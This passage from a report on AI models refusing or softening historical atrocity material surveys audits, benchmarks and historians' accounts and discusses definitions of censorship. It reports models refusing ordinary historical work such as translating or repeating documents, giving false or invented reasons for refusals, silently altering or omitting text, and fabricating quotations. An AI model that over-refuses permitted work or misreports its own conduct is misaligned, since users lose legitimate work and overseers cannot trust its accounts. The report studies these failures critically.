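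A model may also refuse a prompt once and accept it the next time. GPT-4.1 did not refuse the Wikipedia article on anti-abortion movements in the regular runs, but it refused 75 times when Dai and colleagues sent the article another 100 times. If a model refuses a page only one time in ten, an auditor who sends it five times has a 59% chance of seeing no refusal (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Repeats are expensive, though. One run of the Wikipedia articles through GPT-5 cost $150 to $210, so a hundred runs would cost at least $15,000.

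As with platforms' error rates, a low average can hide a problem with one topic. In *ConsistencyAI* (2025), only 95 of 37,500 queries still ended in an error after up to five retries. But about 70% of those errors were on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and all the errors on that topic came from two models made by the French company Mistral. The cause could be a safety rule or a technical fault.

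### Requests to criticise governments

In March 2026, the Oversight Board audited models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The prompts named four targets in each place, such as the leader or the government as a whole. The Board sent each prompt five times, in English and from Australia, and received 13,524 usable replies. It switched off the cloud services' content filters, so the refusals came from the models. Its automated judge agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a sample of 390 replies.

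Two of the seven prompts asked for critical material: a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. On average, the models refused 14% of these requests about the permissive places and 34% about the restrictive ones. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. The 95% confidence interval is very wide (2.75 to 27.1), partly because the audit covered only ten places.

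The average conceals large differences between models. The text of the study gives both rates for eight of the ten:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
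| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

These are the Board's short names for the models, and the one it calls Claude Sonnet 4 was version 4.5. A separate table on Taiwan gives different rates for some models, apparently because somebody mixed up the names of the Google and DeepSeek models, and also those of the two OpenAI models. The figures match the text once the names are rearranged.

Taiwan fits poorly with the idea that models apply each place's laws. It protects political speech well, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate, higher than any other permissive place. The models may have been reacting to the dispute with China rather than to any law in Taiwan.

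Some refusals cited rules that do not seem to exist or apply. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, and one reply ruled out flyers against "any other specific political leader". But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, although the request came from Australia. The Oversight Board warns that a model's explanation is not reliable evidence of why it refused. Mittal similarly found that models often break the rules they state.

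The Board could not identify the cause of the gap. Models may learn it from their training data, or developers may add it later, deliberately or by accident. The Board calls the possible result "censorship-by-proxy". Meta funds the Board through a trust, and one of the ten models was Meta's, but the Board says the company had no part in the research.

None of the prompts in this audit involved a record of an atrocity. Writing a protest flyer creates new political advocacy, unlike translating a record, which restates something that already exists. The requests about violence asked for arguments or poems, not accounts of past killings. A model that won't criticise Xi Jinping might also be reluctant to summarise testimony from Xinjiang, where China has detained Uyghurs on a huge scale, but the audit did not test that.

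### Refusals that cite length

The Wikipedia audit is closer to a historian's work, because the models received finished text and only had to repeat it. Many refusals were apparently about the amount of text, including 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals in its first run, which cited length. Over the whole study, Dai and colleagues found that length accounted for 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5.2% of GPT-5's.

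GPT-4.1 refused to repeat 3.9% of the articles and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. Without the refusals that cite length, the rates are about 1.2% for GPT-4.1 and 1.1% for GPT-5. On this rough calculation, GPT-5 was much more willing to repeat long articles but hardly more willing to repeat sensitive ones.

The reason a model gives for refusing may be wrong. GPT-4.1 declined to repeat the article "Persecution of Uyghurs in China", citing its length, detail and sensitivity. The article was longer than 97% of the set, but GPT-4.1 repeated a longer one in more than 380 cases. From mid-August 2025, when the model refused an article as too long, the researchers shortened it to 19,000 characters and tried again. GPT-4.1 then repeated some of these articles but refused others again, still citing length. An archivist can make the same check by sending a long deposition in parts.

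GPT-5's low refusal rate also leaves out replies in which it didn't openly refuse but did something other than what the user asked, sometimes offering a neutral summary or a copy of the text with the graphic parts removed. Dai and colleagues describe such replies but do not count them as refusals. A user who is offered a copy with passages removed at least knows that something would be missing. DeepSeek gave less warning when they asked it to repeat an article on Taiwan and it produced a text calling the island an "inalienable part of China" instead.

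OpenAI's separate content filter provides more direct evidence about rules against violence. It flagged 2.4% of the articles, and violence was the reason for 81.5% of the flags, or roughly 60 articles. These included historical and educational pages, an article on human rights in Turkmenistan, and a biographical passage about the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and their daughter. OpenAI says the filter is not meant to catch neutral descriptions of violence in context, so many of these flags look like false positives. Users would not necessarily lose the flagged text, because developers decide how to handle flags.

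The August 2025 rise in GPT-4.1's refusals about Israel is based on few articles. Each topic had only about ten, so four more refusals would be enough to produce the rise from 20% to 60% for one topic, Israel's global image. The researchers reran some of the abortion articles 100 times to check a similar jump, but they report no such check for Israel.

### Location, language and the choice of judge

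Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues tested whether AI models answer the same request differently when the country or language changes. They presented their paper, *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, in February 2026 at NDSS, a computer security conference. They collected 1,118 questions and statements about politics, religion, sexuality, hate speech and other sensitive subjects, and translated them into 13 languages. They sent selections of these to 15 models, using servers in 12 countries for the models that run online, and gathered more than 700,000 replies.

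The team counted outright refusals and what it called soft moderation, which includes evasive answers, heavy disclaimers, missing information and falsehoods. The measured rate of soft moderation depended on which model judged the replies. A classifier the team trained labelled 54% of replies as soft moderation, while ChatGPT labelled 17% and Gemini 16%.

Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions of moderation. One prompt was the statement that gay people are a burden to society, and Gemini replied that it strongly disagreed and explained why. The team's classifier counted this reply as moderation, but the other two judges did not. A historian who wants to know whether models withhold facts would agree with the other two judges, because the reply withheld none.

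The classifier's training may also have made it too sensitive. Its examples of unmoderated text were replies to harmless remarks, such as one about sunny weather, and its examples of moderated text were replies to offensive or dangerous prompts. It could sort such examples fairly well by recognising sensitive subjects. It must have learned something more, because it labelled as moderated only 13% of the replies from a model without safeguards. Two people checked over 12,000 of its labels and judged 91% of them correct, but they were presumably using the team's broad definition.

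The comparison between countries is weak because the same models were not available in all of them. Russia had the highest overall rate, 33.0% against an average of 29.8%, but only three of the eight online models were available there. Those three included Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the highest rate of all the models, but not GPT-4.1, which had the lowest. Russia's rate may be higher only because the models available there were stricter.

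Comparing one model across countries avoids this problem. When Lipphardt and colleagues sent Gemini 2.5 Flash their statements about German politics, it moderated more than 50% of those sent from India, about 35% of those sent from Germany and about 29% of those sent from Brazil. The differences are large, though they sent each query only once.

Rates also varied by language, with soft moderation affecting 24.9% of replies to Zulu prompts and 14.3% of replies to German ones. But German had the highest rate of outright refusals, at 13.3%, so the totals were closer, at 33.8% for Zulu and 27.6% for German. The researchers suspect that models are more cautious in Zulu because their training data contains little of it. If so, models could be similarly cautious with testimony in other languages that have little digital text. However, the filter in Tekgürler's study blocked similar shares of the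 Ottoman and German texts.

A model can also answer the same question differently in different languages without refusing. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a study published in *Nature* in May 2026. ChatGPT said that China is not generally considered a democracy when asked in English, but that the answer depends on the definition of democracy when asked in Chinese. The researchers attribute such differences to training text that governments have influenced, but they found no evidence that any government had set out to change the chatbots' answers.

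One exchange in the NDSS study concerned an alleged atrocity. When the team asked Qwen 3 about the persecution of Uyghur Muslims, it replied that the Chinese government had always protected ethnic minorities and had never set up "re-education camps". A simple refusal count would record this as an answer.

### Counting what models leave out

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, measured refusals and omissions. They call a refusal "hard censorship" and an omission "soft censorship", without implying that anyone intended either. They used 156,486 replies from 14 models to the request "Tell me about" followed by the name of one of 2,371 political figures. The prompts were in the six official languages of the United Nations, although not every model supported all six.

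The team divided refusals into three kinds:

- **Error.** The service returns an error message instead of a reply.
- **Canned refusal.** The same message appears word for word in response to different prompts.
- **Generated refusal.** The model composes its own refusal.

The first two suggest a filter or fixed rule around the model, and the third suggests the model's training. An archivist with a batch of failed translations could sort them the same way to guess what blocked each one.

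In the audit by Noels and colleagues, refusals made up 3.3% of the replies. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Gemini refused more often with Google's default filters of the time than without them, but the two conditions used different versions of Gemini, so the filters may not explain the whole gap.

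Another language model judged the replies, and some of its labels were doubtful. For example, it labelled Gemini's reply to a question about Michael Collins a refusal, although the reply began by explaining that both an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut had that name.

To measure omissions, the team used lists of things that a description ought to mention. One list contains 14 internationally prohibited crimes, including genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes, corruption and drug trafficking. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified each description by whether it presented the person as having committed the crime, fought against it, both or neither. If at least 80% of the models that gave a valid description mentioned an accusation, the team counted its absence from any other valid description as an omission.

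With valid descriptions from all 14 models, the 80% rule requires 12 of them to mention the crime:

| Models that mention the crime | Models that do not | Omissions counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 11 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 0 |

The method therefore works for crimes that nearly every model mentions, such as Stalin's. If 12 models leave out a little-known massacre, the method counts no omissions, though this failure would worry a historian most. The models were also trained on much of the same text, and the 14 included two versions each of Gemini and Llama. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among 14 independent historians.

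Noels and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between models does not establish truth. They add that most of their models were Western, which may exaggerate omissions by the others. The samples for some regions were also small. The models agreed on a crime for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China, so one omission raises a model's omission rate for China by 11 percentage points.

Claude, YandexGPT and Wenxiaoyan, a Chinese model made by Baidu, tended to omit more than the others, but they also wrote the shortest descriptions, less than half as long as DeepSeek's. A shorter biography leaves out more of everything. Even so, counting omissions showed that Wenxiaoyan often left out accusations against Chinese figures, which counting refusals alone would have missed because the model seldom refused to discuss those figures.

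*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), a benchmark of historical revisionism, uses a better standard for atrocities. Its judge compares each reply with a true account and a false one that the researchers prepared. A reply fails if it leaves out the central atrocity or describes the victims in the perpetrators' terms, for instance by calling political dissidents merely criminals. An omission counts as a failure even if every model makes it. However, someone has to write the true account, which is difficult when historians disagree. The judge also counts some ambiguous wording against the model, so it could fail a reply that is cautious but accurate.

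### Questions about named massacres

*High-Risk Memories?*, cited earlier on moralising replies, is the audit closest to this report's subject. It tested ChatGPT, Bard and Bing Chat with 74 questions about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine, each asked in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Two people compared the 666 replies with answers based on the work of Western and Ukrainian experts.

No chatbot gave fully accurate replies more than about half the time in any language. The chatbots usually did well on Babyn Yar, the ravine in Kyiv where German forces and their helpers murdered about 33,000 Jews in September 1941, though ChatGPT gave the number as 30,000 to 60,000. They did worse on less famous killings, such as the pogrom in Lviv that year. Google's safeguards stopped Bard from answering some questions. Most of the answers counted as missing for Bing Chat were irrelevant replies, apparently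 because it did not recognize terms such as "Banderites", a name for followers of the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera. This evidence suggests that in 2023, wrong answers were a greater risk than refusals for someone asking a chatbot about a massacre.

The paper appeared in April 2026 but uses replies collected in September 2023, with each question asked only once. Its figures are a poor guide to current chatbots. Models may still be less accurate on lesser-known killings, since they learn mostly from what people have written.

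General tests of over-refusal don't fill the gap. XSTest, which *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) lists among its references, contains safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), along with questions that a model should refuse. Some of the safe ones concern historical events, but they are single questions, so a model could answer all of them and still refuse to translate three pages about a mass shooting.

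No one appears to have published an audit that tests a wide range of current models on real atrocity documents and counts what they refuse or leave out. The nearest substitutes are the Swiss court's test of five models, mostly on sexual offences, and the interviews that Zhu and colleagues gave to two small Llama models.

Such an audit would not be hard to design. Historians could choose pages from several atrocities, including some that perpetrators wrote, and add equally violent pages from ordinary criminal trials. They would list the names, numbers and acts on each page before giving it to any model, so that they could detect an omission even if every model made it. The auditors would then have each model translate each page several times, with and without its archive label, and have bilingual readers check a sample of the translations.

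The set would need to be fairly large. If a model refuses 2% of such pages, an auditor who tests 100 of them once each has a 13% chance of seeing no refusals (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). With 200 pages, the chance falls to about 2%.

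## What historians and memorials report from their own use

Historians have also described using AI models in their own research and teaching. They usually know a document well enough to notice omissions and errors that an automated count can easily miss. But a single report cannot show how often a failure happens, and historians have little reason to write an article when a chatbot transcribes forty letters without trouble.

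The wording of a request also affects whether a model answers. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) describes an earlier audit in which models refused sensitive questions asked directly, but often answered them when the user gave a plausible professional purpose. Historians seldom print their full prompts or say how many times they tried, so one reported refusal is weak evidence about a model's general behaviour.

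### Documents that chatbots would not read

Waddington and de Blacquiere-Clarkson, of the University of Leeds, report in *The humanities must have a role in overseeing AI ‘censorship’* that Google's Gemini Advanced stopped partway through digitising a Nazi document and displayed a message that it could not complete the task. Waddington, a historian of Nazi foreign policy, describes two similar failures in *The Presence of Absence* (2026).

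In one case, Waddington gave a chatbot a link to a Yale University website and asked it to analyse the Hossbach Memorandum, the notes of a 1937 meeting at which Hitler told his military chiefs about his plans for expansion. The chatbot answered that, as a language model, it could not help. In the other case, Waddington uploaded the record of a conference Hitler held with his commanders on 23 November 1939. The chatbot recognised the document's title and date but then broke off, saying it was unable to process the file. This may be the same event as the Gemini failure, in which case the three reports describe only two refusals.

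Waddington calls such replies "will not" disguised as "cannot". This is probably right about the conference record, because the chatbot had already begun to read it. The case of the link is less clear, because some chatbots cannot open web pages. A historian could check by giving the same chatbot a harmless document of the same length in the same way. If the chatbot reads that one, inability does not explain the earlier reply.

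Both documents are mostly about strategy and contain little graphic detail, so a rule against gore is an unlikely cause. A filter may have reacted to Hitler's name or to the text's Nazi origin. Something similar seems to have happened when researchers preparing a conference asked an AI system for a poster titled "GenAI and Genocide Studies". According to Waddington and de Blacquiere-Clarkson, the system flagged "genocide" as inappropriate and suggested "G Studies", though the researchers lost no historical information.

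One early case is unusual because the company, Microsoft, explained it. Semafor's *Microsoft’s new AI didn’t want to talk about the Holocaust* (2023) recounts that in February 2023 a reporter asked Microsoft's new chatbot what the Holocaust was. The chatbot said it didn't know how to discuss the topic. In a new window, it began to answer, then deleted what it had written. When asked why, it apologised and said it had thought the subject "might be too sensitive or upsetting" for the reporter.

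Microsoft said instead that a second AI system, which checked everything the chatbot wrote, had deleted the answer. The chatbot had therefore invented a considerate motive for a deletion it had not made. The product has changed many times since, but the case is still a good reason to distrust a chatbot's account of its own refusals. After the reporter told it to speak more freely, the chatbot also discussed Holocaust denial, which it had at first refused to do.

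### Summaries that make testimony milder

The Cornell historian Jan Burzlaff studied ChatGPT's summaries of testimony that Holocaust survivors recorded in La Paz, Kraków and Connecticut in 1995. ChatGPT's summary left out that the mother of seven-year-old Luisa D. cut her own finger to feed her daughter.

Burzlaff blames the way AI systems work, not a safety rule. According to Scimex, he thinks they rely on "pattern, frequency, and proximity", so they produce a coherent account and do badly with whatever does not fit. A mother feeding her child blood is very far from a common pattern. The seriousness of the omission depends partly on the length of the summary he asked for, but most historians would keep this act even in a single paragraph, because a reader learns more about the family's situation from it than from a general statement about thirst.

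Todd Presner and his colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, report a wider set of patterns in the collection by Lee and colleagues. They found that models often describe well-documented events accurately, but also leave out important information at random, avoid politically charged words, and tend to turn atrocities into stories of redemption that end with a moral. Typical phrases include "humanity's darkest chapter" and "beacon of hope". Presner and colleagues call the result "Holocaust vibe", meaning text that feels right to a reader but is not tied to the evidence.

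A journalist at The Forward, an American Jewish news outlet, noticed the same optimism in a Google AI system, which repeatedly wrote that "many people" had stood against the Nazis and protected Jews. Some people did, but a student who read only this would be badly misled about how many.

Harm-avoidance training could cause such softening, since a model trained to avoid graphic detail might drop the cut finger and keep the mother's love. Dai and colleagues saw something similar when GPT-5 offered a copy of an article with the graphic parts removed. There are at least two other possible causes. A summary has to leave most things out, and a model that favours common material will leave out the unusual. People who rank a model's answers during training may also prefer a hopeful ending, even if no rule requires one.

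In June 2025 Waddington asked four leading models to explain effective forest management, and their answers are some of the best evidence that models omit things without any safety rule. All four answers were detailed, but none mentioned Indigenous practices, which environmental researchers have documented extensively. A newer model also left them out in March 2026. No developer has a reason to forbid the subject, and the models supplied the missing material as soon as Waddington asked about the omission. Historians can ask the same kind of follow-up question about testimony. If a model readily describes the cut finger when asked what Luisa's mother did, it probably didn't leave the detail out because of a rule.

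Jordan Sand, a historian of Japan at Georgetown University, found that models also favour a familiar story when they have no document. For *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (2026), Sand asked three chatbots what a Japanese schoolgirl had written in her diary about Saipan, the Pacific island that American forces captured in 1944. Her family had printed the diary privately, and the passage is not online. The girl was in the Japanese countryside throughout, but she had read newspaper reports of civilians killing themselves on the island and hoped to become a woman "no weaker" than those who had died.

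Gemini described the diarist as a typist on Saipan who watched the American fleet arrive and moved from "pride and duty" to "profound disillusionment". It took the diary's supposed opening words from a soldier's diary that popular accounts of the battle often quote. ChatGPT also made up quotations. DeepSeek replied, correctly, that it knew of no reliable public record of such a diary. The invented girl is easier for a modern reader to sympathise with than the real one, who admired the suicides. Neither Gemini nor ChatGPT appears to have had the real text, so they cannot have been censoring it.

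These cases make summarising and averaging the more likely explanation for Burzlaff's example. The cause of the sanitised vocabulary that Presner and colleagues describe is harder to identify, because developers do train models to be careful with charged words.

A researcher could separate the causes better by counting details. Suppose a testimony contains 50 details, 20 of them violent, and a summary has room for 10. If violence made no difference to the selection, about four of the ten would be violent. Chance would produce a summary with one or none only about 3% of the time, so a model that regularly did this would be avoiding violent details. The researcher would have to compare the result with historians' own summaries of the same length, in case the violent details were less important. Testing an open model before and after its developer trained it to answer users would show whether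 that training caused the avoidance, though such training covers much more than safety.

Presner's laboratory has begun a project, funded by a $308,000 grant, that includes tracking over time how Claude, Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT answer questions about the Holocaust, according to Brenner (2026), in *Team led by Todd Presner receives $308,000 grant*. The team will also test whether pointing a model to reliable sources makes its answers more accurate.

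### Image generators and the Holocaust

Victoria Grace Richardson-Walden directs the Landecker Digital Memory Lab at the University of Sussex, which studies digital technology in Holocaust memory and education. In 2024 the lab found that commercial image generators refused almost every request for a picture of the Holocaust. According to Computer Weekly's *Researchers say AI fails to describe complexities of Holocaust*, OpenAI's DALL-E offered only substitutes such as a wreath, elderly hands with a barbed wire fence, and something like a ghost in a library.

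In *AI, Holocaust Distortion and Education*, Richardson-Walden calls it a relief that restrictions on these tools stop people from simply using them to "imagine" the Holocaust. But the restrictions were easy to get around, and doing so produced questionable results. Richardson-Walden also fears that if people come to rely on such systems every day, an event that the systems never show might fade from public awareness. The lab wants developers to find a middle ground by talking to museums and researchers.

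The restrictions were also inconsistent. Midjourney, another image generator, readily produced German soldiers from several wars but never a swastika, according to GZERO Media's *AI doesn't understand race or history*. In April 2026 ChatGPT refused to make Waddington a picture of a German soldier in 1940, which it said was more closely associated with Nazi ideology, but made one for 1941. That explanation makes little sense, because in 1941 Germany invaded the Soviet Union and began mass shootings of Jews there. The different results may have been due to chance, and the explanation may have been made up afterwards.

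An image generator can still produce inaccurate pictures after its restrictions are relaxed. Google's Gemini generated a historically false image of a German soldier from 1943, apparently because Google had tuned it to show people of varied ethnicity. Waddington and de Blacquiere-Clarkson recall that Google temporarily withdrew the image generator after a public outcry.

### The memorials ask for stricter rules

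By the end of 2025, Holocaust memorials were more worried about the number of fabricated pictures than about AI models refusing requests. On 13 January 2026, German memorials, archives and museums published an open letter about "AI slop", low-effort AI-generated material that accounts post in bulk. Examples included invented scenes of prisoners reuniting with their liberators and of children crying behind barbed wire.

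The letter blames content farms that use the emotional force of the Holocaust to earn advertising money, and others who want to blur the facts or reverse the roles of victims and perpetrators. Jens-Christian Wagner, who directs the foundation in charge of the Buchenwald memorial, pointed to pictures of well-fed prisoners that suggest the camps weren't so bad. CBS News' *As world marks International Holocaust Remembrance Day* (2026) also describes a widely shared picture of a little girl on a tricycle. The people who published it passed her off as a 13-year-old from Berlin who died at Auschwitz.

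The English text, Arolsen Archives' *Consistent action against AI-generated Holocaust distortions on social media platforms*, asks platforms to do five things:

- work with memorials and archives on better detection
- act against distorting AI content before users report it
- let users report such content as misinformation
- stop the accounts behind it from earning money
- label all AI-generated content, and remove it if the label is missing

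Germany's culture minister supported labelling and, where necessary, removal. Iris Groschek, a historian at Hamburg's memorials, said that none of the American social media companies had replied two weeks after the letter. TikTok had replied that it wanted to cut off the accounts' earnings and introduce automated checks.

Between June and August 2026, Benjamin Possin collected 100 fabricated Facebook posts about concentration camps for the Neuengamme memorial in Hamburg. In *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte*, he counted how many carried a sign that AI had made them.

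| Sign of AI | 50 images | 50 videos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's own label | 52% | 16% |
| An AI company's watermark | 2% | 26% |
| No sign at all, even in prominent comments | 34% | 48% |

The posts came from 60 accounts, and their captions were nearly all in English. None went viral, and the median post had 115 likes, so Possin sees the danger in the number of posts. The sample was not random. It began with searches for Neuengamme, continued with whatever Facebook suggested, and limited the number of posts from the most active accounts.

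Of the posts, 33% showed solidarity among prisoners, 28% showed grateful prisoners with their liberators, and only 11% showed anyone dead or badly injured. Possin concludes that the posts romanticise the Holocaust more than they play it down. Presner and colleagues found a similar optimism in text.

Possin suggests that the fakes may show few bodies out of respect for the dead or because of the platforms' strict rules on violence. Facebook may also have removed bloodier fakes before he could collect them. Whatever the reason, a filter that checks only for gore would pass most of these fakes and flag many authentic photographs of corpses from the liberated camps. The memorials' demands would work better because they concern whether a picture is genuine, who profits from it and whether it is labelled. However, detection software could mistake a damaged or restored photograph for a fake. The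 memorials hold many of the originals, so their offer to help improve detection is a sensible response to that risk.

### Inventing a picture and showing a record

The Arolsen Archives signed the letter, and they also publish many of their own wartime records online. These actions are consistent, because refusing to translate a prisoner's diary withholds evidence but refusing to generate an invented scene at Bergen-Belsen does not.

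The two outputs also differ as evidence. The black border on two of the Birkenau photographs shows where the photographer stood. A generated picture records no real place, and its details are only what the system calculated to be likely. The memorials also warn that people who have seen many fakes may start to doubt real photographs. A developer therefore has a much better reason to refuse a request for an invented camp scene than one for a translation or a description.

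Museums have used AI to colour photographs of victims, and some have generated childhood pictures of survivors for whom none exist. Jana Keck, a digital historian who contributed to the collection by Lee and colleagues, says such pictures are meant to create empathy but are seldom clearly labelled. Image generators also tend to turn women into implausibly young, conventionally attractive girls. Keck considers whether a distorted image is better than none and concludes that museums should not use current tools to depict what nobody recorded.

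For institutions that do so anyway, Keck recommends avoiding systems such as Midjourney for Holocaust pictures, marking any invented person or stage of life as speculative, and documenting the models and data. Keck prefers drawings like those the cartoonist Amy Kurzweil made of her grandfather, a survivor. Viewers can see that a drawing is an interpretation, whereas a photorealistic image looks like a record.

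A system asked for a picture of a camp could show an archive's photograph with its caption and source. This would partly answer Richardson-Walden's worry about an invisible Holocaust, because it would keep the event visible without adding to the fake images. It would also serve a student better than a picture of a wreath.

### A link to a neo-Nazi edition

Too little caution can also damage historical work. Waddington asked ChatGPT for the exact publication date of *Der Giftpilz* ("The Poisonous Mushroom"), an antisemitic children's book from 1938. The date matters because Germany annexed Austria that March and the Nazis organised a nationwide pogrom in November.

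ChatGPT first named the book's publisher, Julius Streicher, as its author instead of Ernst Hiemer. It then pointed to a mention of the book in Joseph Goebbels's diary, which Waddington confirmed. When Waddington asked again later, it said the diary did not mention the book. In another session, it linked to a supposedly scholarly resource that was actually a neo-Nazi edition on the Internet Archive, with a preface honouring Streicher as a martyr.

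Waddington recognised the edition on opening the file, but a student might have cited it. Blocking the book would be a poor remedy, since historians of Nazi propaganda need to read it. The chatbot should have identified who produced this edition, as a careful library catalogue would, and offered a better one. A filter that scored the chatbot's reply for hateful words would probably have passed it, because the reply was polite and the hatred was in the linked file.

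Mistakes in description can be just as serious. When Waddington asked a system to describe an antisemitic German election poster, it identified a group of figures as idealised "Aryans". They were caricatures of Jewish politicians, and the poster's argument depended on that, so a blind researcher who relied on the description would have misunderstood the poster. Training the system to be wary of guessing people's ethnicity might have contributed to the error, but the system may simply have misread the drawing.

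Systematic tests suggest that models are less reliable on atrocities that are less written about. In *From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial*, Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues (2025) asked five models questions based on deniers' claims about the Holocaust, the Holodomor (the Soviet famine in Ukraine), the Cambodian genocide and the genocide of the Tutsi in Rwanda. They asked each question in English and a relevant local language. The models were generally accurate on the Holocaust but more inclined to accept a denier's framing on Cambodia. The researchers point to differences in training data. Khmer, Cambodia's main language, accounts for about 0.12% of material on the web, compared with about 20% for English. A stricter rule against denial would do little to improve a model's answers about an atrocity if the model lacks information about it.

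Waddington and de Blacquiere-Clarkson want developers to publish their filtering criteria, let verified researchers override the filters, and include people from the humanities in the teams that test models before release. An override could have helped with the Hossbach Memorandum, but not with the neo-Nazi edition or the misread poster, where no filter had intervened. In cases like those, users need to know how to check a source. Waddington still uses AI for research, and has used it to build archival databases in days and to find Japanese foreign ministry records. At Leeds, Waddington's students spend nine weeks comparing models' answers about genocide and political violence with the published scholarship, and testing how wording changes what a model will say.

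## Whether an unintended refusal is censorship

Waddington and de Blacquiere-Clarkson put the word "censorship" in quotation marks when they describe Western AI systems that block historical material by accident. Their caution makes sense, because calling something censorship is usually an accusation, and people disagree about who can fairly be accused of it.

In an invented case, a historian pastes a survivor's 1946 deposition into a chatbot and asks for an English translation. The survivor describes soldiers shooting villagers at a ditch. The chatbot refuses, although nobody at the company that made it wanted to hide the massacre.

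### Three definitions

Some people hold that only a state can censor. On this view, the refused translation is censorship only if a government ordered the refusal or pressed for it. This definition has the advantage of reserving a serious word like "censorship" for the state, which is also the only body that can imprison historians.

The distinction between state and private censorship is hard to apply where governments work through companies. *Introductory framework*, by Kaminski and Prakash, lists several kinds of censorship between a direct state ban and a purely private decision, including private censorship that a state directs or merely enables. The historian Ada Palmer argues in *Tools for Thinking About Censorship* that nobody should draw a line between state and private censorship, because censoring regimes have always relied on frightening other people into censoring for them.

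One of Palmer's examples involves a rule against gore. In the 1950s American politicians could not censor comic books themselves, so they pressured publishers, who set up the Comics Code Authority to do it. Its reviewers were stricter with Black characters than with white ones. They called a drop of sweat on a Black astronaut's forehead too graphic because readers might mistake it for blood. Someone who saw only that decision would have thought the reviewers were squeamish, because the bias was visible only when compared with their treatment of white characters.

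A broader definition covers deliberate suppression by anybody. The philosopher J.P. Messina, in *Private Censorship*, defines censorship as "the attempted suppression of expressive content" motivated by the censor's belief that the content is dangerous, contrary to orthodoxy or bad for the censor's own material interests. By this definition, an editor who drops a story because it might upset advertisers is a censor, but an editor who rejects an article to make room for a better one is not. Nor is a teacher who makes pupils raise their hands, since the rule has nothing to do with what they say.

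Whether the refusal to translate the deposition is censorship depends on why the chatbot refused. If the company's policy forbids all descriptions of graphic killing because they might hurt readers, the company has deliberately suppressed the content as dangerous. That is censorship in Messina's sense, even though the company had never heard of this massacre. Messina adds that censorship can be justified, so the policy is not necessarily wrong. If the policy allows the translation and a filter blocks it by mistake, the refusal is not censorship in this sense, because nobody tried to suppress the deposition.

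Under the broadest of the three definitions, a system censors if it regularly keeps the public from lawful material, whatever the intent. A filter that regularly blocked testimony would qualify, but one refused deposition would not. Noels and colleagues end up using the word in a similar way. They first define censorship in language models as deliberate, then explain in a footnote that they will use the term more loosely because researchers often cannot tell what a developer intended.

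This definition can easily cover too much. Archives have digitised only a small part of their holdings, and models handle Khmer poorly. Both regularly keep people from records of atrocities, but it would be odd to call either censorship. Messina makes a similar complaint about theories that count every restraint on speech as censorship, since they leave it unclear why censorship matters. A sensible limit is to count only the effects of rules about content, which would include a violence filter but not a shortage of scanners.

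| Why the chatbot refused | Act of a state | Deliberate suppression | Systematic effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A government told the company to hide this massacre | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The company bans all descriptions of graphic killing | No | Yes | Yes |
| The policy allows testimony, but the filter often blocks it | No | No | Yes |
| A chance refusal that does not recur | No | No | No |

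Most of the refusals that researchers have documented probably belong in the third row, where the definitions disagree.

### Collateral censorship

Legal scholars use the theory of "collateral censorship" to explain why a company might block too much without wishing to silence anyone. Michael Meyerson coined the term in *Authors, Editors, and Uncommon Carriers* (1995), defining it as a private party's silencing of other people's communication. Balkin's *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (2018) uses a narrower definition, in which the state threatens one party, such as a website, to control what another party says there.

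*Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity* (Wu, 2011) explains why a website that is legally liable for its users' posts removes posts that the writers would have risked publishing. Writers may earn a reputation, warn others, take revenge or enjoy expressing themselves. The website gets almost none of these benefits, and a single post hardly changes its advertising income. Yet it faces the same penalty as the writer, with less knowledge of whether the post is true and less time to find out.

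Operators may delete the most valuable posts first. Wu gives the example of a message board about companies, whose operator might delete every allegation of wrongdoing because it cannot tell which are true. Testimony that names a killer carries the same kind of risk, and the operator lacks the witness's strong reason to accept it.

Balkin and Wu both limit the theory's scope. A newspaper is liable for its reporters' articles, but it has its own reasons to defend them, so liability does not make it unusually reluctant to publish them. Wu concludes that a company in the position of an original speaker should be liable as one.

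### Whether AI developers have the same incentives

An AI developer is neither clearly a speaker nor clearly an intermediary. Its model writes the English sentences of a translation, so a court might well treat the developer as a speaker. The American law that protects websites from liability for their users' posts probably does not cover text written by the developer's model. Yet the developer cares no more about this particular deposition than a message board's operator cares about one post. It may therefore face a speaker's legal risk while gaining only what an intermediary would, which is a worse combination than the one Wu describes.

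Suppose a developer earns one cent from translating a page for a historian, and the translation has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a lawsuit or scandal that costs $50,000. The expected cost is five cents, so on that page alone, the developer does better to refuse, even if the translation is worth $20 to the historian.

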